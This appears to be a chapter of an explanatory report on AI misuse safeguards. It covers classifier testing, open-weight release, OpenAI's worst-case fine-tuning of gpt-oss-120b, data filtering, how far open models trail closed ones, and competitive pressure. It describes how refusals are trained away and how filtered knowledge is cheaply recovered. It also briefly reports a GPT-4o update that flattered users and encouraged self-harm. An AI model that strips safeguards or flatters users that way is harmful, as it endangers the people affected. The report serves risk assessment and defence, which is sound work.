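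The deployer can test a narrower classifier without adding risk. It runs the narrower version alongside the current one, lets only the current one block requests, and records where they disagree. Suppose the narrower version would allow 30,000 requests a month that the current one blocks. Reviewers read 3,000 of them, chosen at random, and find nothing harmful. They can then be 95% confident that fewer than one in 1,000 of these requests is harmful, using the standard rule of thumb of dividing three by the number checked.

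Up to 30 harmful requests a month could still get through. A deployer might accept that for a filter on swimwear pictures, where each mistake does limited harm, but not for one on biological weapons. Reading all 30,000 requests would help, but a skilled attacker can make a request look like ordinary research, and a month of traffic may include no skilled attackers. Before loosening a weapons filter, the deployer would also need to pay experts to attack both the current filter and the narrower version, and compare how often they got past each.

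## When a release cannot be recalled

A company can adjust safeguards after launch only while the model runs on computers the company controls. In April 2025, outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that OpenAI released that August. People were downloading it from Hugging Face more than 3 million times a month, and OpenAI couldn't take those copies back.

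People also change the copies, as they did with the face-swap tools. Casper and colleagues report that modified open image generators have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, and that people have retrained thousands of open text models to switch off their safeguards. Someone with enough data and effort can undo the safeguards of any open model, so its maker can only hope to make this harder.

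The maker therefore has to judge an open-weight model by what other people could turn it into. A release-day test of how often it refuses harmful requests is nearly useless for this, because refusals are the easiest part to remove.

### OpenAI's worst-case test

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b, OpenAI tried to make it as dangerous as possible, a process that Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) call malicious fine-tuning in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed a skilled attacker who could collect specialised data and spend millions of dollars on computing but couldn't train a comparable model from scratch.

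OpenAI wanted to know whether an attacker could bring the model up to the company's High level of risk, and whether releasing it would give wrongdoers much that they couldn't already download. The company first trained the model to stop refusing, which brought refusals of unsafe requests close to zero without making it less capable. It then trained one version further on biology, with web browsing, and another on hacking exercises. It compared both versions with o3, a closed OpenAI model it had rated below High, and also compared the biology version with the best open models of the time.

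The biology version improved a lot, partly because it no longer refused. It still scored below o3 on all but one of OpenAI's biology tests, where it was one point ahead, and it was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. In separate tests by SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, a Chinese open model.

The hacking version hardly improved. Without hints, neither it nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks. The hacking version usually failed because it managed its time badly, struggled with its tools or gave up too early on promising approaches, problems that have little to do with security.

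OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b after concluding that it would not reach High capability even in an attacker's hands. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that two more Chinese open models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out partway through the testing. Both were good enough at biology that gpt-oss-120b no longer looked like a significant advance, so its marginal risk fell within weeks even though the model had not changed.

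### What the test could miss

This is a far better test than counting refusals, but it gives only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had fairly little training data and used simple agent software. They also didn't teach the model the dangerous material that OpenAI had filtered out of its original training data. Their comparison probably overstates the model's risk relative to other open models, because they didn't give those models the same extra training.

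The hacking result may be the least likely to hold. If the model failed mainly because it managed its time and tools badly, better agent software could later fix some of that, and whoever wrote the software wouldn't need to know anything about hacking.

OpenAI asked outside experts, including METR, to review the method. METR (2025) reports that it could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days, and that it didn't assess whether OpenAI should release the model. OpenAI adopted 9 of METR's 17 recommendations. METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six most urgent ones, but had only partly addressed its request for clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but didn't share them. Outsiders can therefore see that the model scored below o3, but not how close it came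 to the High threshold.

METR also points out that OpenAI's assumptions about the attacker left out some realistic cases. A biology start-up with more money than the imagined attacker might retrain the model extensively for its own research and publish the result. A criminal who started from that improved version would need less skill and money than OpenAI assumed, because the start-up would already have done the expensive retraining.

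The worst-case score also needs a larger safety margin than a hosted model's score, because the margin has to last for as long as people use the copies, rather than just until the next review. Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a score of 60 and testers miss four points. If other people's improvements add one point a month for two years, the maker should release it only if it scores below 60 − 24 − 4, or 32. The hosted model in the earlier example had the same alert level, although it was improving three times as fast.

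### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

A developer can also try to keep dangerous knowledge out of a model, so that an attacker has little to extract. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several language models from scratch, some of them on data without documents related to biological threats. Their strict filter used a list of keywords and removed 8–9% of all documents. A milder version sent some of the flagged documents to a classifier and restored those it judged harmless. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing used for training, and the models trained on filtered data did as well as the others on unrelated tasks.

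Models trained on data with certain subjects filtered out resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on text about those subjects. Safeguards added after training are much less durable, and attackers can usually undo them within a few hundred steps.

Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that reversing the filter would take less than $100 of computing if the attacker already has suitable text. O'Brien and colleagues think getting that text is the real obstacle. Their fairly harmless substitute and its tests cost more than $200,000 to create, and dangerous material would be harder to assemble. Filtering would therefore stop a casual user much more reliably than a well-funded group with its own biologists.

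The filtered models could still use dangerous information if someone included it in a request. Combining filtering with a safeguard added after training helped, but no combination withstood every attack.

Maiwald and colleagues tested filtering the training data of models that work with proteins instead of ordinary language. These models are usually small and open-weight, and they could help someone design a dangerous virus. Removing viral proteins from the data made the models, especially the larger ones, worse at tasks involving viruses and barely affected their performance on other proteins. But most of the loss was in one family of viruses, and restoring the lost ability cost at most about $80 of computing.

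A newer method adds a step to filtering. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) removed medical documents from the training data, then used some of them at regular intervals during training to push the model away from medical knowledge. They chose medicine as a harmless stand-in for a dangerous subject. Compared with filtering alone, an attacker needed about three times as much further training to recover the knowledge in their smallest model, and about twenty times as much in their largest.

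The method worked better in larger models, which is encouraging, but the largest had only about a billion parameters. Twenty times a tiny amount is also still small. The attacker needed about 2 million tokens of medical text, roughly the length of fifteen novels. The method also made the models somewhat worse at biology, which is closely related to medicine.

How well filtering training data works seems to depend heavily on how the developer does it. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material out of gpt-oss-120b's training data and roughly halved several other biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues found that the halving had no substantial effect on what the model could do. Casper and colleagues conclude from studies so far that filtering works best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering, and less well when it targets niche topics. It also doesn't reliably prevent behaviour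 that takes no special knowledge, such as toxic language.

Preventing the use of AI for hacking is still an unsolved problem, because attackers and defenders need much the same knowledge. A model trained without examples of software flaws would be a poor choice for writing secure programs.

Filtering can work alongside verified access. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), which studies filters that remove individual words instead of whole documents, suggests offering a filtered model to the public and a fully capable one to trusted users. The developer could add the removed material back fairly efficiently instead of training a second model from scratch. A maker of open-weight models could publish the filtered version and host the fully capable one.

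Before training starts, a developer has to decide whether to filter the training data. There is no model to test at that point, so the decision always rests on a forecast of what the model will be able to do.

### Two years of the cost model

The model that compared early, prepared and reactive policies covered 12 months, which is too short for a release that can't be recalled. The table below extends it to 24 months, with a 10% chance that the system becomes dangerous at month 6 and the same costs as before.

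| Release and policy | Expected cost over 24 months |
|---|---|
| Hosted, reactive | 10.4 |
| Hosted, prepared | 14.2 |
| Hosted or open, early | 34 |
| Open, no safeguards | 36 |

Building safeguards early costs 10 and running them costs 1 a month, for a total of 34. If danger arrives, a hosted deployer that waited pays 10 to build the safeguards and 14 to run them for the rest of the period. Four months of harm add 80, bringing the total to 104, or 10.4 on average. The maker of an open model released without safeguards can't stop the harm, which continues at 20 a month for 18 months and totals 360, or 36 on average.

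Over 12 months, releasing the open model without safeguards would have led to a total loss of 12, compared with 22 for the early policy. After 22 months, the early policy has the lower total loss, so a developer that looks only one year ahead can choose the wrong policy even if its forecast is right.

The figure of 34 assumes that the safeguards built into an open model hold, which research on filtering doesn't yet justify. If attackers remove them right away, the full harm is added to the 34, for a total of 70. If the model has a 10% chance of becoming dangerous, the safeguards would have to stop about 94% of the harm to be worthwhile. At a 30% chance, they would have to stop only 31%, so safeguards that stop only some of the harm may still be worthwhile for a model that is more likely to become dangerous.

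Hosting leads to much smaller losses than either open release in this example, but the calculation leaves out the benefits of openness. People can run an open model privately, adapt it and study it, and no company can later change or withdraw it. At a 10% chance of danger, those benefits would have to be worth about 24 over two years to make an open release with lasting safeguards as good as a hosted one.

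### How far open models trail closed ones

A wrongdoer who can't get past a closed model's safeguards can wait for an open model of the same strength. Several groups have estimated how long that takes.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag of the best open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months on average |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability since January | 4 months on average |
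| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6–7 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | 17 selected benchmarks | 4–6 months on public tests, 8–10 on private ones |

Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists all three of its estimates, and the latest is for GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. The figures in the table don't show a clear trend, because they measure different abilities in different ways. The forum analysis *How far behind are open models?* found a longer lag on tests whose questions are private. Makers of open models may be preparing for the public tests, which would make the shorter estimates too low. By contrast, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* acknowledges that it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because AISI didn't tune its tests to them.

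If open models stay six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, then in about March or April 2027 people will be able to download one as good at hacking as GPT-6 Astra. AISI warns that its estimate can't be used to predict whether open models will match the sudden jumps that the best closed models made in spring 2026.

### Using the gap to prepare

Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, notes in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* that the most advanced model becomes more expensive to train every year, but matching what last year's best model could do becomes much cheaper. An ability that first takes a world-class computing centre may run on a good home computer a couple of years later. She argues that society should use the time in between to strengthen its defences.

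Governments that tried to stop anyone from gaining a dangerous ability would therefore have to monitor more and more people. Toner compares this to a world in which building a bomb took less uranium every year, until anyone with a large enough plot of land was a suspect. She agrees with supporters of strict control that the danger is real, and criticises opponents who show only that control would fail.

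Toner's alternative is the "adaptation buffer", the time between a clear forecast of a dangerous ability and when almost anyone can get it. Governments and companies could use this time to help power and water utilities improve their security, screen orders for synthetic DNA, stockpile protective equipment and detect outbreaks sooner. They can lengthen the buffer by forecasting better or by delaying wide release, and Toner supports limited delays for that reason.

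Some evidence from 2026 supports her. Anthropic's partners found more than 10,000 serious software flaws while the public did not yet have a model as strong as Mythos Preview. But finding a flaw protects users only once they install the fix, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. In October, Epoch AI reported that GLM-5.3 could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks after the fixes were published but before users received them. Each attack cost about $1,000.

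The most serious objection is that the buffer may be too short. Six months may be enough for a software company to repair its main product, but probably not for a small hospital to replace old equipment or for a country to build up vaccine production. Toner acknowledges this and is pessimistic about society's chances if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also notes that a new technique could suddenly make models that people already have much better at hacking. A buffer based on the lag between model releases would then give no warning.

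The buffer also helps only if people use it to prepare. The company decides when to release the model, but hospitals, governments and software firms have to do most of the preparation, and many of them may not know that time is running out. There are also some harms they could do little about anyway, since a school, for example, can't make its pupils' photographs resistant to nude-image tools.

People who favour strict control can add that one successful biological attack might kill millions, so accepting that the ability to carry one out will eventually spread is too dangerous. Toner replies only that permanent control would probably fail too, and would greatly restrict freedom. Her argument therefore supports preparing during any delay, but gives little assurance of safety once the delay ends. It is strongest for hacking, where defenders can use the same models as attackers and can often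 get them first.

### When a rival has fewer safeguards

The strongest challenge to a cautious company is that people it turns away will use a less guarded rival. GLM-5.2 is one such rival. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that the model refused none of the tasks that the non-profit SaferAI gave it in offensive hacking and in biology that could be used for harm.

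Switching can also save money. AISI estimated that a long simulated attack cost about $85 to run with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and just over $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although DeepSeek's model did not get as far. A wrongdoer who switches gets a model that is several months behind but escapes monitoring.

There is little direct evidence on how many wrongdoers switch tools when blocked, because a company can see that an account has gone quiet but not where its owner went. The indirect evidence is mixed. Committed users do move, as some did after Reddit banned its deepfakes forum in 2018, going to a site that later held 43,000 videos. But the state-sponsored group that Anthropic caught in September 2025 had chosen Claude Code, which ran on a company's computers and left records, even though the group could have downloaded an open model. It presumably thought the closed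 model was enough better to justify the risk, and a block would have taken that advantage away.

Some harm also depends on a particular service and can't easily be reproduced elsewhere. Grok posted its fake images publicly in reply to the victim's own pictures, where there was already an audience. Someone who switched to a private nudify site could still make the image, but would have to find another way to spread it.

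A safeguard's effect depends on how many of the people it blocks switch to another tool, and how useful that tool is. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company blocks 100 wrongdoers. If 40 switch to a tool half as useful and the rest give up, the harm falls by 80%. If 90 switch to a tool 90% as useful, it falls by only 19%. As open models catch up, the second case becomes more realistic for skilled attackers, though people acting on impulse may still give up.

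OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) allows the company to adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, and publicly acknowledge the adjustment. It must also judge that the adjustment won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards "at a level more protective".

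Public acknowledgement is the most useful condition because it lets outsiders challenge the decision. The last condition is weak, since a company could do very little and still be more protective than a rival with no safeguards. OpenAI also makes all these judgements itself, and it has a commercial reason to loosen its rules.

A series of small adjustments could each satisfy the condition about overall risk while the total risk keeps growing. In the cost model, a maker that expects a rival to release an equally dangerous open model at month 12 can attribute only the harm from month 6 to month 12 to its own release without safeguards. Its expected cost then falls from 36 to 12, well below the 34 for lasting safeguards. But if the rival reasons the same way, both release without safeguards, and the harm still continues for 18 months.

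Wallace and colleagues warn about this in their study, although its comparison with other open models helped justify releasing gpt-oss-120b. They recommend that makers consider a model's absolute risk as well as the risk it adds. A maker could guard against this by comparing each release with both the latest open models and those available at a fixed date, such as a year earlier. It would then count small increases together, and a rival's release during testing could not hide the whole increase.
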